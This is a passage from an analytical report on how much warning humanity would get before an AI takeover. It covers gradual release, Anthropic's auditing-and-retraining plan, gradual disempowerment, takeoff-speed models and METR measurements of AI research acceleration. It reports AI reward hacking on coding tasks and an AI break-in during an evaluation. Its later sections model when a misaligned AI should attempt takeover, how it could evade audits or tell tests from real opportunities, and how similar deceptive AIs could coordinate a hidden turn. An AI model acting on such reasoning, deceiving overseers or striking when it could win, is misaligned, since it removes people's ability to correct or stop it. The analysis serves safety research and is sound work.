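The evidence for this case is reasonably good for broad measures of ability. A search through the history of technology found several leaps worth more than a century of earlier progress, but few relative to how hard the researchers had looked. One study of language models predicted average scores on large collections of tests to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. Another came within one point across 17 tasks, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Performance on individual tasks does sometimes jump, but it almost never goes from chance level to above 90% in a single increase in scale.

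An error of 20 points is large if the question is whether a model can carry out a dangerous task. More seriously, all this evidence is about AIs' capabilities, and the treacherous turn depends on what they choose to do.

Shah and colleagues admit that automated research could leave people "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. They would fundamentally reconsider their approach if a new paradigm replaced today's methods, and they do not entirely rule out a leap from a radically new training technique within the present paradigm. They expect AI will have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety as it moves beyond human ability, and they describe the handover as a period of elevated risk. In the fastest part of the transition, what people learned would therefore depend on AIs whose aims they had only partly checked.

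### Learning by releasing weaker systems

AI companies can also affect how gradual the transition is. In a statement published before its 2025 page on safety, OpenAI wrote that it has to learn by releasing less powerful versions first, to minimise situations where there is only "one shot to get it right". The aim is to avoid Yudkowsky's first critical try, or at least to reach it with as much experience as possible. OpenAI also wrote that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe, but that the final stages would probably go quickly even if the transition began slowly. It called for developers to coordinate on slowing down at critical points.

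The 2025 page goes further and treats release as an aid to safety. Its example of the opposite approach is GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. OpenAI at first withheld the full model because it feared malicious use, and the page presents this as the approach for a discontinuous world.

Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI and took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2, rejected this account. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that the company was already taking the gradual approach when it released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one. He said none of the caution depended on thinking that AGI would arrive in one leap. He worried that the new account creates a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing models unless somebody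 has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

Brundage is right that caution and gradual release go together. A company that releases a model in stages can stop after the first stage, but it learns little about danger if it never expects to stop. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports gradual release for now, with proper precautions, but "if and only if" companies use it partly to work out when to stop. He says that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but nobody knew that beforehand, and OpenAI released it in stages to find out while the company could still switch it off. He therefore distinguishes models that stay on a company's servers from models whose weights anyone can download, which the company can't recall.

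Whether a series of releases is gradual depends on the size of the steps. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the method works best when companies release models very often and change little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI would do this. Mowshowitz lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the systems that already felt like leaps. He expects the most important leaps to come later, when greater ability will cause existing safeguards to stop working and make failures more dangerous at the same time.

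Releases also have effects beyond what people learn from them. Mowshowitz thinks ChatGPT mattered mainly because it drew attention and investment into AI. If he is right, a release can give people experience with one system but leave them less time before the next.

The reply to OpenAI that MIRI published criticises the reasoning more broadly. Its author argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, developers should wait until they know how to avoid this, and that nothing in science obliges anyone to run an experiment that might be fatal. The piece compares OpenAI's appeal to uncertainty with a tobacco industry advertisement from 1954 and an oil company's from 1997. It also questions OpenAI's hope that more capable AI will help to align superintelligence. Such an AI has to be capable enough to solve a very hard research problem but not capable enough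 to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows where those two levels lie, how far apart they are, or whether they differ at all.

The comparison with tobacco is a bit unfair, since OpenAI's page says plainly that AI could cause irrecoverable harm. But the point about the two levels is serious for anyone who relies on gradual progress. If the levels are far apart, developers will have several generations of useful and fairly safe AI researchers to work with. If they are close together, developers can still reach the dangerous level before they have had much help, even when progress is perfectly smooth. OpenAI accepts that its experience has limits, and the same page calls lessons from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

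### Catching misaligned systems and trying again

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) sets out the most explicit plan for learning from repeated failure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named the plan after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. It does not expect anyone to understand alignment well enough, in the time available, to predict whether a particular attempt will work, so it hopes to catch the attempts that fail.

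The company trains a model as well as it can and audits it several times along the way. Auditors try to provoke bad behaviour, and they examine the model's internal workings for signs of aims that do not appear in its answers. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, such as a badly designed reward or mislabelled data. The company then rewinds the training, changes it and tries again. Once a model passes, the company releases it, keeps monitoring it, and goes back to repair it if a new warning sign appears. Anthropic gives the example of Claude 3.7. Tests on partly trained versions found signs that the model was cheating on coding tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed this.

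None of these checks is reliable enough alone. Anthropic is betting that half a dozen good ones, working in different ways, would catch any dangerous misalignment in an AI of roughly human-expert ability. To escape them all, the AI would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, hide them from researchers who can read and alter its internal states, and tell real opportunities to misbehave from artificial ones.

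Repeated attempts have a cost, which a small calculation makes clear. Suppose each attempt at training produces a misaligned model with probability *m*, the audits catch a misaligned model with probability *d*, and well-aligned models always pass. The company retrains until a model passes. The chance that this model is misaligned is then

$$\frac{m(1-d)}{m(1-d)+(1-m)}$$

Suppose the audits catch 95% of misaligned models. If 40% of training attempts produce a misaligned model, the company needs one or two attempts on average to get a model that passes, and that model has a 3% chance of being misaligned. If 95% of attempts produce a misaligned model, the company needs about ten, and the chance is 49%. A company that has had to retrain many times should therefore trust the eventual pass less, even though the audits are equally good in both cases.

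The calculation also assumes that *d* stays constant. Anthropic warns that each round selects slightly for models that can evade the checks. With excellent versions of all its proposed checks, it thinks a company might go through thousands of rounds without much harm. With only two or three checks and bad luck, a handful of rounds could let a dangerous model through.

Anthropic admits that the plan has other weaknesses. Many warning signs will be ambiguous, and it says that how thoroughly a company should investigate them depends partly on whether its rivals are already taking greater risks. Competition could therefore weaken the response to a warning even when the audits work. Anthropic also expects the plan to start failing once AIs far exceed human ability, especially at reasoning about AI safety, because they might find ways past the checks that no human tester would think of.

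The record of actual failures fits the gradual view fairly well so far. Cheating on coding tasks came first and did little harm. The break-in at Hugging Face the following year was far more serious, but people stopped it and learned a good deal from it. However, that break-in happened during an evaluation. Plans based on the gradual view rely on failures during testing doing little harm, and this will be less true as the systems under test become more capable.

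### Losing control without a failure

In everything discussed so far, the warning comes from an AI doing something its makers did not want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of the world, and be unable to regain it, even if every AI did what its owner asked.

They think institutions serve people partly because of votes, boycotts and strikes, but more because institutions need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of its income. A company that wants to make money must therefore usually hire people and sell them what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse to obey.

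AI then becomes better and cheaper at more and more of this work, and companies, armies and workers each respond in ways that are sensible for them. A company that insists on human review of every decision loses business to one that does not, and an army that keeps humans in charge of every step may fall behind a rival's. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to do, which makes those jobs harder to fill and gives employers another reason to use AI.

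As institutions need people less, they have less reason to look after them. Suppose taxes on wages and household spending provide 80% of a government's revenue. A general strike threatens most of its income, so it has to bargain. If taxes on AI companies later provide 90%, the government can wait for the strike to end, and an AI-run security service may be able to stop protests before they start. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that depend on oil revenue, which need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them.

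Something similar could happen to culture. Movements that destroyed their followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm an idea could do. If AIs can create ideas and pass them to one another, an idea can spread without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early and mostly harmless example of Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. Models from other companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

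A healthy government might restrain the economy, and public opinion might restrain the government, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also flow the other way, as when companies use profits from AI to lobby against limits on it. Even a fix that works can create a new problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people have enough to live on, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them.

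In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford to live. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, has put a 50% chance on humanity going extinct after gradually ceding control to AGI, most likely between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's estimate and a very high one, but he uses "gradual" for a process that could take only about a decade.

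### Why spreading the risk may not help

People who find a long run of failures reassuring expect to notice each failure, fix it and do better next time. Gradual disempowerment makes each of these steps harder. There may be no incident to investigate, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes a loss of control without a single responsible agent or defining event. An audit of the kind Anthropic proposes would find nothing wrong, because the individual AIs are not misaligned.

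The usual indicators could even look good, with rapid economic growth, low crime and efficient public services. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model of automation in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Someone who relied on wages as a warning sign would feel reassured while workers still had bargaining power.

Repair also becomes harder with time, because people correct their institutions through votes, strikes, protests and public argument, and they would be losing these powers. After an ordinary AI failure, people are usually better able to prevent the next one, but here a year's delay leaves them with less power to act. This is one way to reach Kokotajlo's point of no return.

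A usable warning would then have to come from measurement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions it makes, and the complexity of new laws, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. These proposals are sensible, but nobody yet knows which values would be dangerous, so a government would have to act on trends that somebody could always explain as harmless.

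The weakest part of the argument is how little resistance it allows for. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so he expects serious social conflict as AI spreads. The mere expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank. Jedlička raises a similar objection to Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which many smaller harms from AI slowly weaken society until it collapses.

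His objection is a reason to think a quiet, uninterrupted loss of human influence is less likely. Mass unrest over AI would be alarming, and it might come early, while workers could still win concessions. But resistance would have to succeed in many countries at once because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, if only some give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least influence. People could also treat the conflict as an ordinary dispute about jobs and settle it with money, without addressing the loss of influence.

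### What the two versions imply for defence

| Kind of defence | If misaligned AIs fail visibly | If people lose influence gradually |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Protection of society | Very useful, because it can stop systems of middling ability, and each incident shows what to strengthen next | Secure software and medical stockpiles help little; people need to protect their incomes, their votes and their part in decisions |
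| (b) Monitoring and security inside AI companies | The main source of lessons, and a limit on the damage | Finds little to report while each AI does as its owner asks; somebody also has to monitor the economy and government |
| (c) Alignment research | Can proceed by trial and repair, at least up to roughly human-expert ability | Not enough alone; researchers also have to study how many AIs and institutions behave together |
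| (d) Institutions able to slow or stop development | Can start small, with signs agreed in advance that lead to a pause | Needed while governments still depend on citizens; limits on AI's role matter as well as limits on its ability |

If failures will be visible, some of the money that would go into specific defences now can instead be spent on the ability to respond to new failures. This includes good records of what AI agents do, the means to withdraw a model quickly, and engineers who are free to work on a new problem. These have to exist before the incident. Somebody also has to decide in advance what would justify stopping, since a company under commercial pressure can always call the latest failure a lesson and continue. Anthropic's plan includes a modest rule of this kind. If attempts to align a model keep failing in consistent ways, the company is to change its plans and explain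 as best it can why alignment looks intractable.

The defences against gradual disempowerment are much less developed. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue, but they regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. Companies will try harder to get round such rules the more money the rules cost them, and the rules will do little unless many countries adopt them. They also propose AI delegates to represent ordinary people's interests in negotiations too fast or too complex for humans, though this would require people to trust yet more AI.

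A similar conflict affects the plan to have AI do most of the safety work. If the main danger is a series of misaligned systems, handing the work over may be the only way to keep up with them. But it is also a clear case of the change that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which people give up an important job because AI does it faster and then can no longer check the results. A developer could reduce this danger by keeping enough human researchers who understand the work and would notice if it went wrong. That would cost money and slow the work, so competition would push companies to stop.

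## How long the warning period may last

Nobody can observe the start or end of the warning period in advance. Forecasters instead estimate related things, mainly the speed of takeoff and the trend in AI capabilities, but neither is the same as the length of the warning period. A three-year takeoff gives no warning if people misread everything that happens during it, while a three-month takeoff could follow ten years of failures that people understood well.

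### How to time a takeoff

The terms used for the speed of an AI takeoff have no fixed meaning. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff slow if it takes years or decades. Bostrom, as summarised by AI Impacts, calls it slow if it takes decades or centuries and moderate if it takes months or years. A two-year takeoff would therefore be slow by the first definition and moderate by the second.

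Christiano defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the rate of recent decades. He reasoned that AI good enough to bring growth of 50% a year would exist some years before AI good enough to bring 100%. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

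The test sounds as though a slow takeoff would bring years of obvious upheaval. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains why it might not, using a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, the figures around the first annual doubling are:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
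|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| +1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output grows by 98% in the four years up to year 0, so this economy only just fails the test for a slow takeoff. Yet at year −3 the economy is growing by about 2% a year, which would alarm nobody, although AI output has been tripling all along. Economic growth therefore gives late warning even when progress is smooth. It may give none if a takeover can happen before AI has spread through the economy, as Yudkowsky expects.

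Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* starts counting earlier, measuring the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that this step needs about 10,000 times more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software). Astral Codex Ten gives his estimate as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Effective compute would have to double every 2.7 months on average to grow that much in three years, so the estimate already includes a large speed-up from money and AI assistance.

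### The loop in which AI improves AI

In the growth equation that Shah and colleagues discuss, progress accelerates if the exponent *γ* is above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a related number, *r*, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* This number, the returns to research, is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research makes software four times as efficient.

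Suppose AIs do all the research and computing power stays fixed. Once the software is twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy improvements have gone, and the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one. The time each doubling takes therefore changes by the factor

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

At *r* = 1, the extra researchers exactly make up for the extra difficulty, and each doubling takes as long as the one before. Above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling is quicker than the last. Below 1, the difficulty grows faster, so each doubling takes longer. Because *γ* = 2 − 1/*r*, *γ* passes 1 when *r* does.

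Davidson and Houlden put *r* somewhere between 0.4 and 3.6. That range leaves almost everything open. Take the invented score from the start of the report, on which a system could take over at 64, and suppose that AIs begin doing all the research at a score of 1 and need three months for the first doubling. The six doublings to 64 then take

- about 70 years if *r* is 0.4;
- 18 months if *r* is 1;
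- just under 14 months if *r* is 1.2;
- a little over 7 months if *r* is 3.6.

The real value of *r* would also change along the way, and would have to fall as software approached the limits set by the hardware.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) think the evidence suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. They also examine two practical limits that the formula leaves out. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and finding better algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. They find possible ways round both, such as using more efficient software to shorten training runs. But if every doubling needed a new three-month run, six doublings would take at least 18 months whatever the value of *r*, so these limits could matter as much for the warning period as the returns to research.

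An intelligence explosion could still happen if the software loop stalled. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two further loops, one in which AI also improves chip technology and one in which it automates the whole process of making chips. These might start more gradually but could still become very fast. A software loop could run inside one company's existing data centres, where fewer people would notice it, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect it to concentrate power in one company or country. The loop through the whole chip industry would involve many countries and industries, and people would see the factories being built.

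### What the newest measurements show

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR considers this estimate very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

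The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to combine many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The document Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and METR attributes the difference to newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the equivalent document for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, had given at least 1.5. All these figures fall within METR's confidence interval, so their rise doesn't show that progress sped up again over those few weeks.

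People outside the companies would have had trouble seeing the change. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one step up with Claude Mythos. Epoch's index, which covers released models, has risen steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. If a company keeps its most advanced systems internal for months, the public has that much less warning than the company.

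METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, again with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Anthropic's researchers use AI mostly as an assistant. In informal polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence, they reported being up to 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. If the polls are even roughly right, something other than researchers' working time must limit the company's progress, or that progress would have sped up by far more than a factor of two. One plausible limit is computing power for experiments, which is one of the two bottlenecks that Eth and Davidson worry about.

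METR's figure may be too high. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look higher by comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR gets only 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understated their ability, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

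Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would give others a roadmap. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own. His reasons are good, but the public still has to take the warning on trust.

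A faster pace of progress would shorten the warning period. Suppose that three years of progress at the old rate separate a usable warning from a system that could take over. The warning period would last 28 months at 1.3 times that rate, 18 months at twice the rate, and 12 months at three times the rate. It would also last about 12 months if the pace is twice the old rate now and keeps doubling every year.

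METR's finding doesn't show that the pace will keep rising. The value of *r* describes what would happen if AIs did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, but at Anthropic people still lead the research and computing power is still growing. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

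Anthropic had also set an early warning threshold for the automation of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review appeared almost four months after that date. Even when a developer names a sign in advance and looks for it, much of the warning period can pass while people argue about whether the sign has appeared.

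OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents succeed at tasks from its own research. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March rate for the shorter tasks. Success also varies with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The company concludes that humans remain central to its research.

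In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks data from real research undermine the better-known forecasts, which are based on test results. He looks at the length of research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time. From June to October, that length grew far more slowly than the forecasts imply, and he says the gap is widening. High reliability also matters for a takeover plan with many steps.

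Newer tests from METR also give some support to his doubts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on abilities relevant to AI research, which it describes as getting harder to measure. Some of its tasks call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models had to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model intensively on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, but it is much harder to do this for choosing a research direction. If judgement turns out to be what limits AI research, the loop may take longer to close than the test scores suggest.

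### From sixteen hours to a working month

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled human. METR's estimates of how quickly the time horizon doubles depend on the period covered. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 89 days on data since 2024, compared with about seven months over 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America gives four months for the original chart. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update adds much longer tasks.

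Reaching a working month of about 167 hours from that limit would require a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours to 167 hours | From 3 hours to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 10 months | about 17 months |
| 4 months | about 13.5 months | about 23 months |
| 7 months | about 24 months | about 41 months |

The last column starts from OpenAI's own research tasks. Its agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their 50% horizon on that work was probably near three hours, far below 16 hours. Changing the starting point matters about as much as changing the doubling time from four months to seven. Both columns assume the doubling time stays constant, but it would shrink if the research loop began.

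Equal proportional increases in the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AIs than tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasts based on trends that include the early, easy stretch may overestimate how fast the horizon will grow.

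Most importantly, the time horizon measures the length of tasks, not their danger. An intruder might need ten minutes to guess a hospital's administrator password and delete its records, while a programmer might need a month to convert its payroll system to a new language. An AI that could do only the first would be more dangerous than one that could do only the second. The test tasks also don't include an opponent who notices what the AI is doing and blocks its access. Finally, the time horizon doesn't measure an AI's aims, so two models with the same horizon could differ completely in whether they would ever attempt a takeover.

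The calculation is more useful for predicting who will do the research. An AI that can finish a month's work without help needs much less supervision than one that must be checked every few hours, so companies will be tempted to run many more of them. On the middle estimates, this could happen within a year or two, without any change in the AIs' aims.

### What forecasters conclude

METR's report led several people to bring their forecasts forward. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published an update in November, and thinks AI that can fully automate AI research is more likely than not to arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance only a little below 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to such AI by the end of 2028. He also complains that METR's report mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying for months, so anyone who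 revised their forecast a lot should have done so earlier.

Some of those company statements rest on evidence that outsiders cannot examine. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) cites internal results for his strong expectation that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own development. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he has seen more than almost anyone, but a company that is raising money also benefits when people expect rapid progress. He also calls for slowdowns and admits that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others, which someone trying only to attract investors would be unlikely to say.

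The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 gives much later dates. The median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) put it at 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from the survey's definition of AGI, which requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could automate AI research well before it passed that test. The survey also predates METR's work at Anthropic. These forecasts deserve weight, but a median of 2050 for AGI doesn't imply that people will have decades to prepare before AI automates AI research.

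Small differences in assumptions explain much of the remaining spread. Over six doublings, an *r* of 1.2 and an *r* of 0.4 imply times that differ by a factor of about 60. Nobody has observed *r* in a laboratory where AIs do all the research. Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and Naam thinks the charts are badly misleading, but both are extrapolating from systems that still need people.

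### Short timelines with a slow takeoff

A "timeline" is the time until AI reaches some level, usually human ability, and "takeoff" is what happens after that. Someone can therefore expect AGI in 2028 but expect it to take 20 years to change the world very much.

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that expecting AGI soon but its effects on the physical world much later now hides most of the disagreement about risk. Ten years ago, people who were relaxed about AI tended to think AGI was a century away. Many of them now expect it within a few years but have not become much more worried. Cotra suspects they still have long timelines, but for AI's physical effects rather than for AGI itself.

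She compares three views of what would happen if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft. She compares them by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year.

- On the fast view, AI research runs away within months, and physical technology hardly changes while it does. Centuries' worth of inventions then arrive in months, weeks or even days.
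- On the slow view, the feedback only becomes strong once machines also do the physical work of producing AI, from chips upwards. People see signs of this before AI can do all of science. The world still becomes unrecognisable within a matter of years.
- On the view she attributes to most sceptics, research goes modestly faster, or AI merely stops it from slowing down.

The fast and slow views imply very different amounts of warning. If the fast view is right, people outside AI companies would see almost nothing unusual in the physical world until the decisive part was over, so they would depend on what the companies measured and disclosed. If the slow view is right, they could watch factories and robots spread. Cotra thinks which view is right also determines whether a lead in AI gives a country a decisive strategic advantage. A six-month lead would probably be enough if it meant weapons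 centuries ahead, but not if it meant slightly better ones.

Differing definitions of AGI add to the confusion. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2027, meaning a competent remote office worker, and superintelligence in 2032. Another expects AGI in 2031, meaning an AI that matches the best experts at everything, and also expects superintelligence in 2032. The first forecast implies a five-year takeoff and the second a one-year takeoff, though both forecasters may expect exactly the same systems on the same dates. Cotra notes that people with the shortest timelines are more likely to mean the milder kind of AGI, which makes their takeoffs look longer than they are. Conversely, two people who both predict AGI in 2028 may disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive in 2029 or 2045, and only the later date leaves time to learn from failures along the way.

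Christiano's test shows some of these differences. If world output doubled in 2031 alone, the takeoff would be slow only if output had also doubled over an earlier four-year period, starting by the beginning of 2027, with growth averaging 19% a year. The world economy is growing much more slowly than that. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2031 is therefore probably predicting a fast takeoff by his definition, even if they call it gradual. A slow takeoff can still follow AGI in 2028, but only if AI then takes many years to spread.

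Some people think this combination is also the safest. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* attributes the idea to OpenAI and finds the case for it stronger than expected. The idea makes some sense, because if AGI arrives while chips are scarce, a new system has less spare hardware to run on, and society gets to know each generation before the next. But while a company can make takeoff start sooner by working faster, it has much less control over how long takeoff lasts, especially once its rivals have AI researchers too.

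## Whether a dangerous system would show itself in time

People could forecast takeoff speed accurately and still not know whether misaligned AI systems would reveal themselves along the way. If some of these systems act before they can win, people will see the failures that the gradual view relies on. But there will be no warning period if every such system waits until it can win, however slowly ability grows.

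### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

Suppose an AI cares only about taking over. It can try now, with a chance *p* of success, or wait until its chance has risen to *P*. Waiting pays only if the AI, or a successor with the same aims, is still there to make the attempt and no rival has taken control first. If the chance of that is *q*, the AI does better to act now when

$$p>qP$$

If *P* is 90%, an AI with a *q* of 90% waits until its chance of success passes 81%, and people see nothing before then. An AI that expects its makers to retrain it next month might have a *q* of only 10%, so it should act as soon as its chance passes 9%. An attempt at those odds will fail about nine times in ten.

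Companies change *q* without meaning to. Replacing models often lowers it, unless each new model inherits the aims of the last. Building AIs with different aims also lowers it, because each AI must allow for the chance that another will win first. A developer could in principle provoke early failures by varying its training methods, but it would need to be confident of surviving them.

The formula assumes that the AI knows these numbers, but a real AI may misjudge them. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, are associated with the idea of a "sordid stumble", the counterpart of Bostrom's treacherous turn. In a stumble, an AI with bad values shows them before it has learned to hide them. For example, a bookkeeping AI might move a company's money into its own account and leave the transfer in the ledger, where the auditor can find it.

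A misaligned AI could plausibly give itself away before it learned to hide its aims, because hiding bad aims takes skill that merely having them does not. The AI has to know what its overseers expect, which of its actions they can see, and whether a situation is real or a test, and it has to get this right every time. But we would get this early warning only if AIs start acting on bad aims before they learn to hide them, and nobody has established that they do.

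### Whether similar systems mean fewer warnings

In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, written in the GPT-3 era, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the speed of takeoff matters less than some of its other features, such as how alike the AIs are. If nearly all of them come from the same training, and that training produces deceptive AIs, they should be able to cooperate easily. They could all behave well until the best moment and then act together. He therefore thought that a warning about deception was unlikely, even if progress is smooth.

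Hubinger expected AI models to have similar aims for several reasons. Companies run many copies of one model. They also build new models by adjusting old ones, which he expected to leave hidden aims mostly intact, and they use existing models to help develop the next. Even a model trained from scratch may pick up the same mistaken aim if the training method stays the same.

One critic in the post's comments replied that companies adapt their models to different tasks, which could give the models different aims, and that similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation. People are built alike and still fail to reach agreements. Even two identical AIs can have conflicting aims if each wants success for itself. The critic then listed five ways people might get a warning and argued that similarity makes only the last less likely. Hubinger disagreed about two of the others.

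| How the warning comes about | Hubinger's view of it if AIs are similar |
|---|---|
| An AI too incompetent to have clear aims does something bad, and it becomes obvious that abler ones would deceive people | He would not call this a warning about deception |
| A misaligned AI tries to deceive people and they catch it | Less likely, because a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle |
| A capable misaligned AI faces replacement and tries a plan that will probably fail | Less likely, because its replacement probably shares its aims |
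| People demonstrate convincingly that an AI is misaligned | Just as likely, but it involves no harm, so he would not count it |
| Another AI exposes the misaligned one | Less likely, as the critic accepted |

Part of this disagreement was over the meaning of "warning shot". Hubinger used the term only for obvious harm in the real world, whereas the critic also counted a laboratory finding that could bring experts to agree. A usable warning doesn't require harm, so the fourth route counts as one if people understand the finding.

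The rest of the discussion was about the order in which abilities develop. A third participant distinguished the ability to take over the world, the ability to deceive people, and the ability to judge whether a takeover would work. If an AI can deceive people and judge its chances before it is able to take over, its first attempt will probably succeed, even if all three abilities have grown smoothly. The critic asked why an AI would save deception for a takeover. It might trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money, as people do, and get caught afterwards. The reply was that an AI with larger plans also has reason to avoid smaller crimes, since its makers would shut it down if they caught it.

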